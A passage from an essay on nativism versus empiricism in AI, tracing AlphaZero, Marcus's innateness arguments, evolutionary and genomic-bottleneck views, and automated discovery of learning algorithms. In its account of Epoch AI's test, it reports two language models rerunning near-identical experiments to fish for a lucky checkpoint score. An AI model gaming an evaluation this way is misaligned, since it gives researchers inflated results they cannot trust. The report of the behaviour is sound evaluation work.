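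Buckner defends a moderate empiricism, which allows a learner to start with substantial general capacities but not with innate theories or concepts. On this view, an empiricist can accept a general-purpose architecture without conceding anything to nativism. A residual network with random weights has no concept of a fork in chess or a ladder in Go, and it has to form any such concept in training.

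Buckner proposes a way to test his empiricism. Without such a test, an empiricist who allows any amount of general machinery could take credit for almost every success in machine learning. Researchers could program some agents with abstract knowledge by hand, give others only general capacities for learning it from experience, and compare them on a range of important tasks. If the agents with built-in knowledge consistently did better, that would count against Buckner's view.

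AlphaZero only partly fits moderate empiricism. Marcus's r, the innate representational formats, is well above zero because the program has a separate output for each kind of knight move before it has played a game. The rules are harder to classify. They would be part of a child's environment, but AlphaZero's designers built them into its search, which makes them look more like k, innate knowledge. MuZero is a better example for empiricists because its search used a learned model instead of the rules.

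### From self-play to the era of experience

Silver and Sutton extended the argument beyond games in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They argued that AI systems were approaching the limits of what they could learn from human data, and that the next large advances would come from agents that learn mainly from the results of their own actions. These agents would learn over long periods instead of in short, separate conversations, and their rewards would come from their environment.

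Sutton has been blunter on his own. In an abstract for a talk, published in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), he wrote that AI had "lost its way" as it became a huge industry, and that it needed agents that learn continually. He objects that language models learn to imitate what people have written and do not go on learning from what happens to them. He returned to the theme in a July 2026 interview, which 金 (2026) published in Chinese as *对话强化学习之父萨顿*. He said that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had shown how much a system could learn from simulated experience, and that the industry had then spent years on human data instead.

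The complaint about imitation is fair to a language model's first stage of training, in which it learns to predict human text. But developers now also train these models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so the models learn something from the results of their own attempts. Most deployed models stop updating their weights, which falls short of Sutton's standard. AlphaZero, the empiricists' favourite example, falls short in the same way, because it learns nothing from the matches it plays after its training ends.

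Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they want to build a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. In 2019, Brooks gave the same figure for the power of a human brain when he complained that Sutton's approach used far too much energy.

Silver left DeepMind to run a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed investment. That September it named six people as cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Constantin (2026) writes in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that Silver thinks language models only recombine what people have already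 written, so he wants agents to make their own discoveries by acting in simulated worlds.

Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, describes the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation", with an agent that learns from its own actions "in a world built to teach it". But somebody has to build that world and decide what can happen in it and what the agent gets rewarded for. The rules of Go had settled most of this long before DeepMind existed. A simulated world that could teach an agent science would require many more decisions from its designers, which is the kind of relocated human work Brooks had in mind. Sutton and Javed's view that the real world is vastly more complex than any simulator is a different reason for doubt.

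Ineffable has not yet produced evidence either way. Constantin noted in September 2026 that it had no product. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* found no papers, benchmarks or demos, and gave a median forecast of February 2028 for a first public result. It rated games or simulated environments the most likely subject, at 33%. Another success in games would be little evidence of whether the approach works where nobody can write down the rules.

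## The nativist case: built-in structure made the game learnable

The parts that AlphaZero's designers supplied included no strategy, but they may have made good play learnable. Marcus (2018) made a similar argument in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. He called DeepMind's Go programs a marvel of engineering and disputed only the lesson their designers drew from them. He thought the programs showed how much a learner gains from starting with the right parts.

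### Four terms

In this paper, Marcus introduced the formula that Buckner criticised, cognition = f(a, r, k, e). The first three terms are innate, which for a machine means its designers built them in before training. Each of the three can be domain-specific or domain-general. The table shows how he classifies the parts of DeepMind's Go programs.

| Term | Meaning | Examples from the Go programs |
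|---|---|---|
| a | Innate algorithms | Monte Carlo tree search; part of the procedure for rotating and reflecting positions |
| r | Innate representational formats | The trees that the search builds; the layout of the board; the rules |
| k | Innate knowledge | The rest of the procedure for rotating and reflecting positions |
| e | Experience | Games of self-play |

Marcus argues that DeepMind's programs have some innate algorithms (a), representational formats (r) and knowledge (k). He is clearly right about the algorithms and formats, since programmers wrote the tree search and the programs did not learn it.

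Marcus's case for k is weaker. AlphaZero's designers dropped the rotations and reflections even for Go, which removes his clearest example. The rules may belong under k instead of r, and later in the paper he calls tree search and convolution knowledge. So k is probably above zero, but the categories overlap so much that this means little. The equation is a useful checklist of what a learner started with, but it leaves f unspecified and its terms have no units, so nobody could use it to calculate how much each item contributed.

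No one could build a learner without innate algorithms (a) and representational formats (r). Marcus cites Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorem for a, and a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues for r. AlphaZero therefore could not have been a literal blank slate. This doesn't undermine a moderate empiricism like Buckner's, but it corrects the impression the AlphaGo Zero paper gave with "without Human Knowledge" in its title and "tabula rasa" in its abstract. DeepMind gave a more careful definition later in 2018.

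Marcus adds that most of the AlphaGo Zero paper's seventeen authors knew Go deeply. One was Fan Hui, a former European champion, and ten had worked on the first AlphaGo. This is good evidence that knowledge of Go influenced the design. But their expertise could affect the program's play only through what they built, so it shouldn't be counted separately from the design.

### The comparison with Atari

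The paper's main inference starts from an earlier DeepMind program, published in 2015, that learned to play Atari video games. It received the pixels on the screen and the score, and it chose between joystick directions and a fire button. Marcus counts four ways in which this program was closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero:

- its designers did not program in the rules of any game;
- they gave it no encoding designed for a particular game;
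- they did not create extra training examples by exploiting a game's symmetries;
- they gave it no tree search, which he considers the most important difference.

He then supposes that the Atari program could not have reached the highest level at Go without changes. If so, AlphaGo's better performance must come partly from its additional structure.

Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari program on Go, since this would have been easy, and never reported the failure. He offers no direct evidence. DeepMind would almost certainly have announced a success, so its silence is evidence against one, but the silence is just as easy to explain if nobody ran the experiment. It is also unclear what running the program "unaltered" would involve, because Go has no joystick. Someone would have had to supply an opponent and either a new output format or a cursor to move around the board.

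The guess is probably still right. The Atari games rewarded short-term tactics, as Marcus notes, while a strong Go player has to think much further ahead.

But even a confirmed failure would be hard to interpret, because the two programs differed in more than these four ways. The Atari program had a much smaller network and a different learning rule, and it trained with less than a tenth of AlphaGo Zero's computing power. Its games also stayed the same as it improved, whereas AlphaGo Zero always had an opponent of about its own strength. Any of these differences could explain a failure at Go, though convolution could not, because both programs had it. A better test would remove tree search from AlphaZero and keep everything else the same. Researchers have since run experiments closer to this.

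Marcus goes further when he calls AlphaGo an illustration of "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with". AlphaGo's strength very plausibly came partly from added structure, but most of it could still have come from learning. An empiricist can also accept the added structure if it is general enough. Marcus admits that his positive argument is weaker than his criticism of DeepMind, since he knew of no systematic search for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many problems.

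### What people bring to a new game

In one respect AlphaZero had more built in than people do, since nobody is born with Monte Carlo tree search, the rules of Go or a 19×19 grid. Yet as Marcus points out, a human player can say whether a position is symmetrical, adapt to a board of a different size, or look for a move that deliberately loses territory. AlphaZero could do none of this without retraining, and programmers had to give it the rules of each new game.

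This is a fair account of AlphaZero's limits, but it poses a problem for the nativist case. If people can learn Go well without built-in game trees, then such trees are not necessary for learning it well. Marcus thinks that people start with other things, such as a sense of time, causality and other people's intentions, and combine them to learn how to look ahead in a game. That may well be true, but AlphaZero provides no evidence for it because its designers gave it a finished search procedure.

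Marcus also makes a bolder claim about language, that DeepMind has provided new evidence for the view of Chomsky and other nativists. They hold that children need innate machinery for handling trees, in which words group into phrases and phrases into sentences. Marcus's reason is that DeepMind could not master complex board games without built-in trees. But a Go program's need for game trees is almost no evidence that children need innate machinery for syntactic trees. A game tree records which moves could follow which, while a syntactic tree records how the parts of a single sentence fit together.

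Marcus's point about the narrowness of AlphaZero's success is much better, because it limits the empiricist's claim without relying on an experiment that nobody has reported. Poker players, unlike Go players, can't see everything that matters, and Marcus notes that DeepStack, a successful poker program from 2017, needed related but different built-in structures. In the board game Diplomacy, players form alliances, so they have to work out what other people want. The built-in structures that were enough for Go may not be enough for tasks like these.

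Marcus also predicted that many kinds of task would need their own innate parts, such as geometric building blocks for understanding three-dimensional scenes. He thought a system that could play both Atari and the board games would probably need more machinery than either existing program. MuZero later played both with one algorithm, using a learned model instead of the rules, which counts against his guess.

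### Ten candidates and six core systems

At the 2017 debate, Marcus proposed ten things that designers might build into an AI system:

- representations of objects;
- structured, algebraic representations;
- operations over variables, such as "double x", which work for any value of x;
- a distinction between types and tokens, for example between pawns in general and this pawn;
- the ability to represent sets, places, routes, obstacles and individuals that persist over time;
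- affordances, meaning what an object allows someone to do with it;
- spatiotemporal contiguity, the connectedness of things in space and time;
- causality;
- translational invariance, which lets a system recognise the same thing in different places;
- a capacity for cost-benefit analysis.

LeCun replied that nothing on Marcus's list needed to be innate. Marcus later decided that the list was too short, since it left out time and perhaps the ability to infer other people's intentions. AlphaZero's convolutional layers plainly gave it translational invariance. Marcus also quotes LeCun's own 1989 paper on convolution, which reported that networks generalise better as designers build in more knowledge.

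Some of the items come from Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). Others come from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who holds that infants begin with "core knowledge" of a few basic subjects. In an email that Marcus quotes, Spelke describes at least six systems. They deal with objects and their motions, agents and their intentions, social beings and their interactions, approximate number, the geometry needed for navigation, and that needed for recognising objects. She doubts there are many more, because an infant with many systems would need more information to work out which one to use. Margolis and Laurence think Spelke provides powerful support for innate concepts, but they find the focus on six systems "too confining".

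Studies of very young animals give fairly strong evidence that animals do not start as blank slates. Marcus cites experiments in which newborn babies told speech apart from closely matched artificial sounds, and a 2017 study in which late-term foetuses distinguished faces from inverted faces. Newborn chicks also appear to recognise faces. None of these animals had much opportunity to learn these distinctions. Machines might not need the same built-in structure, however, and Marcus calls this an open empirical question.

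Animals also benefit from being born with some abilities that they could have learned. A young ibex on a cliff could die from a fall while learning to walk, and Marcus thinks a robot might likewise do better if it could already walk when it left the factory. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, could lose millions of games with no harm beyond the computing time used.

Marcus uses the ibex to criticise what he calls DeepMind's reductive strategy. DeepMind built a program that played well, then removed as much innate structure as it could without hurting performance. He objects that less innate structure isn't always better, and that the minimum needed for one family of games may be too little for other tasks. The alternative is a top-down strategy, which uses what researchers know about human minds to decide what to build in. He claims only that AI researchers had neglected this strategy, not that it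 is superior.

The top-down strategy seems a reasonable way to find candidates for built-in structure. But researchers find out whether a system needed a part by removing it and retraining the system. A list from child psychology has to pass some test of this kind before a designer can learn anything about machines from it.

### From minds to machines and back

In *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Robert Long (2024) calls a system nativist if its initial state has domain-specific features, and empiricist if its initial state has only domain-general ones. He separates the question of whether nativism is the only possible way to build human-level AI from the question of whether it is the most practical way.

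Long thinks nativism is clearly not the only possible approach. He says arguments that it is borrow from the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument about children, but AI systems often get far more data than people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Innateness and Language* cites an estimate that children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year. At that rate, a ten-year-old has heard at most 70 million words. Developers train recent language models on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), over 100,000 times as many.

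This difference in data makes it hard to draw conclusions about children from machines, or the reverse. Even if children need an innate grammar to learn from 70 million words, a machine with trillions might not. And a child might still need innate help even if a machine can learn grammar from trillions of words. Comparisons in Go have the same problem, because AlphaGo Zero had far more practice than any human beginner.

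AI could provide better evidence about people if researchers trained a general-purpose learner on roughly what a child experiences. If the learner succeeded, nativists could no longer say that such a learner is bound to fail. A failure would be less informative, since someone might later build a better general-purpose learner.

Long also uses evolution to argue that nativism isn't necessary. Marcus had already rejected the idea that evolution is just a slower form of learning, saying that it stretches the word "learning" to cover everything.

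On the practical question, Long sees a trade-off between encoding machinery directly and letting a system learn or evolve it. He sides with the empiricists because, as Sutton argued, general methods with more data and computation have repeatedly outperformed built-in knowledge. *Empiricism in the foundations of cognition* (2023) concluded instead that deep learning did not yet offer empiricists strong encouragement. The progress of language models since then supports Long's view, at least about what works in practice.

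Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. On Long's definition, AlphaZero is a nativist system if the rules of chess and the grids for knight moves belong to its initial state, but looks much more empiricist if they belong to its environment. In *5 myths about learning and innateness*, Marcus (2022) sets a lower bar for nativism, requiring only the belief that "some nontrivial stuff is innate", whether or not it is domain-specific. By that standard Buckner is a nativist, and it is hard to imagine an AI result that could count against nativism. In the same post, Marcus makes fun of people who win the argument by broadening "empiricism" to include every possible process, but broadening "nativism" has much the same effect.

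AI researchers disagree about nativism in this narrower sense. According to *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' announcement of the 2017 debate, Marcus and other critics held that deep learning would be limited without much more innate domain-specific machinery. AlphaZero gives this claim only modest support, because its most important built-in part, tree search, works across many games. Some people think language models vindicate rationalism because the models need built-in biases, but *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) argues that this depends on which kind of empiricism one has in mind.

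### Marcus in 2025 and 2026

Marcus has kept the same general position while the systems have changed. In a 2025 *New York Times* essay, *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, he objected that the field likes AI systems to learn everything from scratch "with nothing built in", and suggested building in basic concepts such as time, space and causality. The complaint is exaggerated by his own earlier standards, since he insisted in 2018 that virtually every AI system contains a lot of unacknowledged innate machinery.

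The essay also declared that progress from scaling, or training larger models on more data, had slowed. Models have improved enormously since then, and Marcus now often argues that the improvement came from something other than scaling. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he discussed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Leaked source code showed that its language model works alongside conventional software, including a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points. Marcus calls this combination neurosymbolic, meaning that it joins neural networks to explicit rules and symbols. He says it explains why Claude Code is better and vindicates him.

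This argument has the same weakness as the one about Atari. The conventional code is there, but its presence doesn't show how much it contributed. To find out, someone could run a weaker model inside the same software and a stronger model with as little software as possible.

Marcus was more cautious in October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the model's architecture or training. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

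In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with help from Anthropic's Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but gave much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance over several months. He also emphasised Lean and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formalised mathematics that people had built over many years. He expects such resources to help little in fields like biology or business, and compared the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

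People clearly supplied a great deal here, and mathlib is as domain-specific as anything in AlphaZero. But Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. Lean mainly checks proofs, so it is more like the referee in a game of Go than a search procedure that finds good moves.

Belle and Marcus (2026) make a more measured case in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. They think neurosymbolic methods are probably necessary for progress but not sufficient, and they leave open how much knowledge should come from experts and how much from data. Their examples include AlphaGeometry, which pairs a language model with a symbolic deduction engine, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, whose designers built in geometric constraints. These are good examples of useful built-in structure, but none starts with anything like the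 understanding of objects, agents and places that Spelke attributes to infants. They therefore support the items about symbols and variables on Marcus's 2018 list much better than the items he took from Spelke.

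## The evolutionary case: structure can come from an outer process

Squirrels bury their first nuts without practice, though nobody designed them to. Their starting structure came from evolution, which is an outer process, meaning a slower process that produces a learner's starting state. Nativists in AI usually picture a researcher deciding what to build into a machine. If something like evolution works for machines, nativists could be right that a learner needs rich structure from the start, even though no person has to write it.

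### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated that sixty people writing code at his pace would need fifty years to program a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation. He suggested programming a child's mind instead and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

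Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be good. An experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to the structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He thought the process would be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

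Turing left open how much mechanism a child machine should have, although the notebook comparison makes him sound like an empiricist. He considered building in a complete system of logical inference. His outer process also depends on people, since the experimenter judges the machines and thinks of the changes.

### A genome too small for a wiring diagram

Evolution produced animals that can do a great deal at birth, without an experimenter to design them. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours. In his best example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Rats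 also have an innate aversion to fox urine, so genes can evidently determine at least some of what an animal wants.

Zador gives a reason to expect evolution to favor inborn ability. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while another starts at 50% and takes a month to catch up. If their adult levels are equal, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive the month. Learning is an advantage when the environment changes faster than genes can. A fruit-eating animal might have an inborn tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

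Zador and three colleagues later put the first part of this into a formula. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) suppose that an animal making a fraction c of its decisions correctly survives each step with probability 1 − α(1 − c), where α measures how much mistakes reduce survival. If α is 0.1, an animal that is right 94% of the time has a 99.4% chance of surviving a step, compared with 91% for one that is right 10% of the time. After ten steps with no learning, about 94% of the accurate animals would still be alive, compared with about 39% of the others. The researchers admit that this doesn't explain why mammals are helpless for so long after birth.

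However much evolution favours inborn skill, the human genome can't hold a list of the brain's connections. Zador's calculation goes roughly like this:

- The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or a little under a gigabyte.
- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 10³ connections, which makes 10¹⁴ connections or more.
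- Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits.
- A full list would therefore take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if all of it described the brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a table of which ones connect to which needs 302² ≈ 91,000 bits, well within the roughly 200 million its genome can hold.

The human genome must therefore carry compressed rules for wiring a brain, a constraint that Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. Short rules can specify large networks. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", for instance, produces a grid of any size. Zador's other example, "given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible", is just as short, but it only sets a goal, and DeepMind's computers had to run more than a trillion simulations to get near it. So a short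 description can leave almost all the work of finding the network to a later process.

The calculation therefore doesn't favour either side by itself. An empiricist can say that such a small genome must leave most of the brain's detail to experience. A nativist can reply that nearly a gigabyte of well-chosen rules could encode a lot about faces, predators and burrows. Which of them is right depends on how much skill can survive compression into the genome.

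### Growing a network from a small "genome"

Shuvaev and colleagues measured this in artificial networks. A large network does a task, and a much smaller one stands in for the genome. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair generates all the large network's weights.

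The researchers gave the large network random weights and trained it briefly on the task. They then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, and used its output as the large network's new starting weights. They repeated this cycle 500 times in the experiment with handwritten digits. Finally, they tested the large network with the weights that the small one generated, before any further training.

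| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% | 10% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% | 10% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 10% | 89% |

In the first row, the small network uses 1,973 parameters to generate 636,010 weights. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the generated weights, so the small network had captured their arrangement as well as their typical size.

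The method also worked for video games. In the Atari game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost perfectly from the start. Networks controlling a simulated cheetah could not be compressed as much, but they made it move in the conventional way, whereas ordinary training often produced cheetahs that earned high rewards by tumbling on their heads or gliding on their backs.

These experiments show that a very short description can contain a lot of skill at a particular task. They give less support to Zador's idea that innate structure lets animals learn quickly. The compressed photograph network had a head start, but from there it improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level. Compressed digit weights slowed learning slightly when the new task was to recognise clothing. Transfer from photographs to house numbers worked much better, cutting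 training from about twenty passes through the data to one. This was as good as copying all the weights, but used 92 times fewer numbers.

The outer loop was also quite unlike biological evolution, because it used gradient descent and wrote what each generation had learned back into the "genome". People did not write the wiring rules, but they supplied most of what the rules came from, including the tasks, the labelled images and the layout of the large networks. For the digits, they also built each pixel's position into its label, so the small network had information about which pixels were neighbours.

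### The newborn zebra

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, used the evolutionary argument against Sutton in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel had presented Sutton's view that animals are thrown into the world and have to make sense of it without labels, and asked why an AI system shouldn't do the same. Karpathy answered that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth. "That's not reinforcement learning," he said. "That's something that's baked in."

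Karpathy doesn't know how to run evolution for AI and doesn't expect developers to do it. Developers instead pretrain networks on internet text, which he calls "crappy evolution". Pretraining is a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work.

Patel objected that the genome is too small to pass on much knowledge. He suggested that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a network the knowledge itself. Karpathy thought this was a fair point, but said that pretraining gives a network both facts and general abilities, such as continuing a pattern it has only just seen. He suspects that the facts hold networks back, and would like to remove many of them and keep the abilities.

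The zebra is a good counterexample to the claim that animals learn everything from scratch. It is also a problem for Patel's distinction, since running after its mother looks more like a specific skill than a method of learning. A digit recogniser that fits into 1,973 numbers suggests that a genome has room for many such skills. But the zebra is little evidence about chess or algebra, which no animal can do at birth. Karpathy's analogy with pretraining is also loose, because evolution did not involve imitating human writing.

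### Whether evolution counts as learning

Marcus objects to calling evolution a very slow kind of learning, as an empiricist might do to count the zebra as support for empiricism. By that standard, he wrote, rock formations are products of learning too. He sees evolution as a way of building prior knowledge into a creature, so it can't be an alternative to prior knowledge.

Unlike the erosion of rocks, evolution accumulates information about what works in an environment, because it keeps the variants that leave more offspring. Zador describes it as a kind of reinforcement algorithm, with the number of offspring as the reward. He adds that it would be about as accurate to call the supervised training of neural networks "supervised evolution", because it has to do the work of both evolution and a lifetime's learning. If so, it is misleading to compare a language model's trillions of training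 tokens only with the words a child hears, because some of those tokens make up for what the child inherits.

But Marcus is right about the dispute between nativists and empiricists. They disagree about what an individual has before it starts to learn, and a newborn zebra has the same abilities whatever we call the process that produced them. The evolutionary view matters more for the question of where the starting structure came from, which Marcus wasn't asking. A machine could have as much innate structure as he wants and owe very little of it to a person's knowledge of the task.

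### Machines that design learners

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed automating the designers' work with an "AI-generating algorithm", which would have to find architectures, find learning algorithms and generate environments to learn in. Clune thought the environments would be the hardest part, and researchers had done little work on them.

Clune argued partly from history. Computer vision researchers first tried to program whole systems by hand. Then they designed the features, such as edge detectors, and let the machine learn how to use them. From about 2012 they trained entire networks from data. Clune expected learning rules and architectures to go the same way, and an automatically designed architecture already held the record on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

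Clune also argued that this is the only approach we know can work, because evolution has already produced the human mind. That proves it is possible, but evolution needed what he calls "unfathomable amounts of computation", and its success doesn't show whether there is a shortcut that people have enough computing power to use.

Researchers have made good progress on finding learning rules automatically. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a search that mutated a population of about 300 candidates and found good ones after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations. The search started from human-designed algorithms such as DQN, which DeepMind had used for its Atari program. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a rule found using only toy environments that achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari games.

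Five years later a DeepMind team that included David Silver published a much stronger rule in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). People normally write a learning rule as an equation, like AlphaGo Zero's loss. The team instead used a neural network, which they call the meta-network. It starts with random weights, so the rule is useless at first. Many agents play different games and use this rule to update themselves. The outer process measures how well they perform and adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have made them perform better. The agents also make predictions that nobody has assigned a meaning, and some of these came to anticipate events such as large rewards.

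The team first ran this process on 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the resulting rule, Disco57, scored 13.86 on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1. That was higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. But the outer process was trained on these games, so results elsewhere are better evidence of a general rule. Disco57 also worked well in games that weren't used to discover it, including NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. A second version, Disco103, was discovered using more varied environments and was stronger still.

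A language model can also propose the changes. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that uses language models to evolve program code, found a new variant of a known learning method for games with hidden information that beat the best existing methods. Turing thought the experimenter's great advantage over evolution was the ability to think of useful mutations, and in AlphaEvolve the language model supplies them.

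### Language models as inventors

In all these searches, people had already defined what kind of thing to look for and how to score it. Researchers usually have to come up with the idea as well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2026) tested whether two language models could do that by having them try to invent a training method that beat a strong baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time and no internet access. Owen compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither language model had seen this method.

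GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Owen and Bye (2026), in a summary with the same title, say that Sol's result would be 35% on a generous count that ignores how much its method slowed training. Even Sol's gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Having the idea was only part of the difficulty, since newer models that probably knew the human method still failed to match it.

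The comparison covers a single task and is a little unfair to the models. People published this method because it worked, and nobody counted the failed human attempts in the same field. Still, the result is good evidence that these models could not yet replace the people who design learning methods.

AI models may already be speeding up AI researchers a lot. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. A separate METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The findings are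 compatible if models mostly help with work that is easy to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents now make progress on such work, but argues that much of AI research is not easy to check.

### What people still choose

An outer process needs a space of candidates to search, an objective for comparing them, and environments or data to test them on. People chose all three in each case below.

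| Case | Search space | Outer objective | Environments or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's child machine | Programs that the experimenter can think of | The experimenter's judgment | Lessons from a teacher |
| Genomic bottleneck | Small networks that turn neuron labels into weights | Closeness to the weights of a network trained on the task | Labelled images, video games, a simulated cheetah |
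| Disco57 and Disco103 | Rules that the meta-network can represent | Rewards earned by the agents | 57 Atari games, then 103 environments |
| Epoch AI's test | Training methods that a model could program and test within its budget | Gain over a baseline | A training task and starting code |

These choices are mostly more general than AlphaZero's separate outputs for knight moves. A person could choose the environments for Disco103 without knowing how to play any of the games well or what a good learning rule would look like. So an outer process can greatly reduce what a designer needs to know about the task. The designer's choices still have large effects, since Disco103 improved on Disco57 when people added more varied environments.

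People also wrote the procedure that adjusts the meta-network. They could use another outer process to find it, but then they would have to design that process too. Evolution did not have this regress because it began without a designer. Clune's plan to generate environments automatically would remove another human task, but someone would still have to specify what makes one environment better than another.

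## Whether competence can be divided into shares

The contributions of design and learning usually don't add up to the whole, so it usually makes no sense to say what percentage of a learning rule like Disco103 came from its designers.

### Bricks, mortar and fields

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to say that a man owes so many inches of his height to his genes and so many to his environment. The psychologist Donald Hebb had made a similar point in 1953 about the area of a field, which depends on its length and width together, so that no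 part of it is due to the width alone.

If logarithms are used to divide a field's area into shares for its length and width, the shares depend on the unit of measurement. The logarithm of the area is the sum of the logarithms of the two sides, so each side's share can be taken as its fraction of that sum. For a field 100 metres long and 10 metres wide, the logarithms are 2 and 1 (in base 10), and the length's share is two-thirds. In centimetres they are 4 and 3, and the length's share is only four-sevenths. Each logarithm compares a side with a reference length of one unit, and no property of the field determines which unit to use.

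Biologists often ask a different question, which is why members of a population differ. They usually use the analysis of variance, which splits the variation in a trait into parts associated with genes, environment and the interaction between them. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which genes and environments happen to be common. He thought biologists should instead study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment.

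The equivalent for a game player is a table of ratings for every combination of parts. These Elo ratings are invented:

| | No learning | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0 | 1,000 |
| Search | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Suppose a tournament includes programs with search, learning, both or neither. Half of the programs have search, and learning is present in half of those with search and half of those without. An analysis of variance then attributes 47% of the variation in ratings to search, 47% to learning and 5% to their interaction. If 90% of the programs have search and learning is still split evenly, the figures become 18%, 80% and 2%, even though each kind of program has the same rating as before. The interaction also looks negligible in both tournaments, although 1,000 of the best program's 3,000 points appear only when it has both search and learning.

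Lewontin pointed out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. If only a tenth of the programs had search and the rest then adopted it, the variance of the ratings would almost double, because learning makes a bigger difference to programs that search. A part that every program has, such as the rules of the game, explains none of the variation, however badly the programs would play without it.

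Lewontin allowed one exception. If the effects are additive, meaning that search adds the same number of points with or without learning, the shares no longer depend on the mix of programs. He thought there was little evidence for additivity in biology, though people often assume it because it is simple. It would be a strange assumption about AlphaZero, because the search uses the network's estimates and the network learns from the search.

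*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) accepts that it makes no sense to divide credit between genes and environment in a single case, but allows that one of them may be responsible for more of the variation across a population. Geneticists can sensibly ask which one is, though the paper argues that analysis of variance is a bad way to find out. The question is less useful for AlphaZero, which is a single case and doesn't belong to any natural population of game programs.

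### Sharing out 3,000 points

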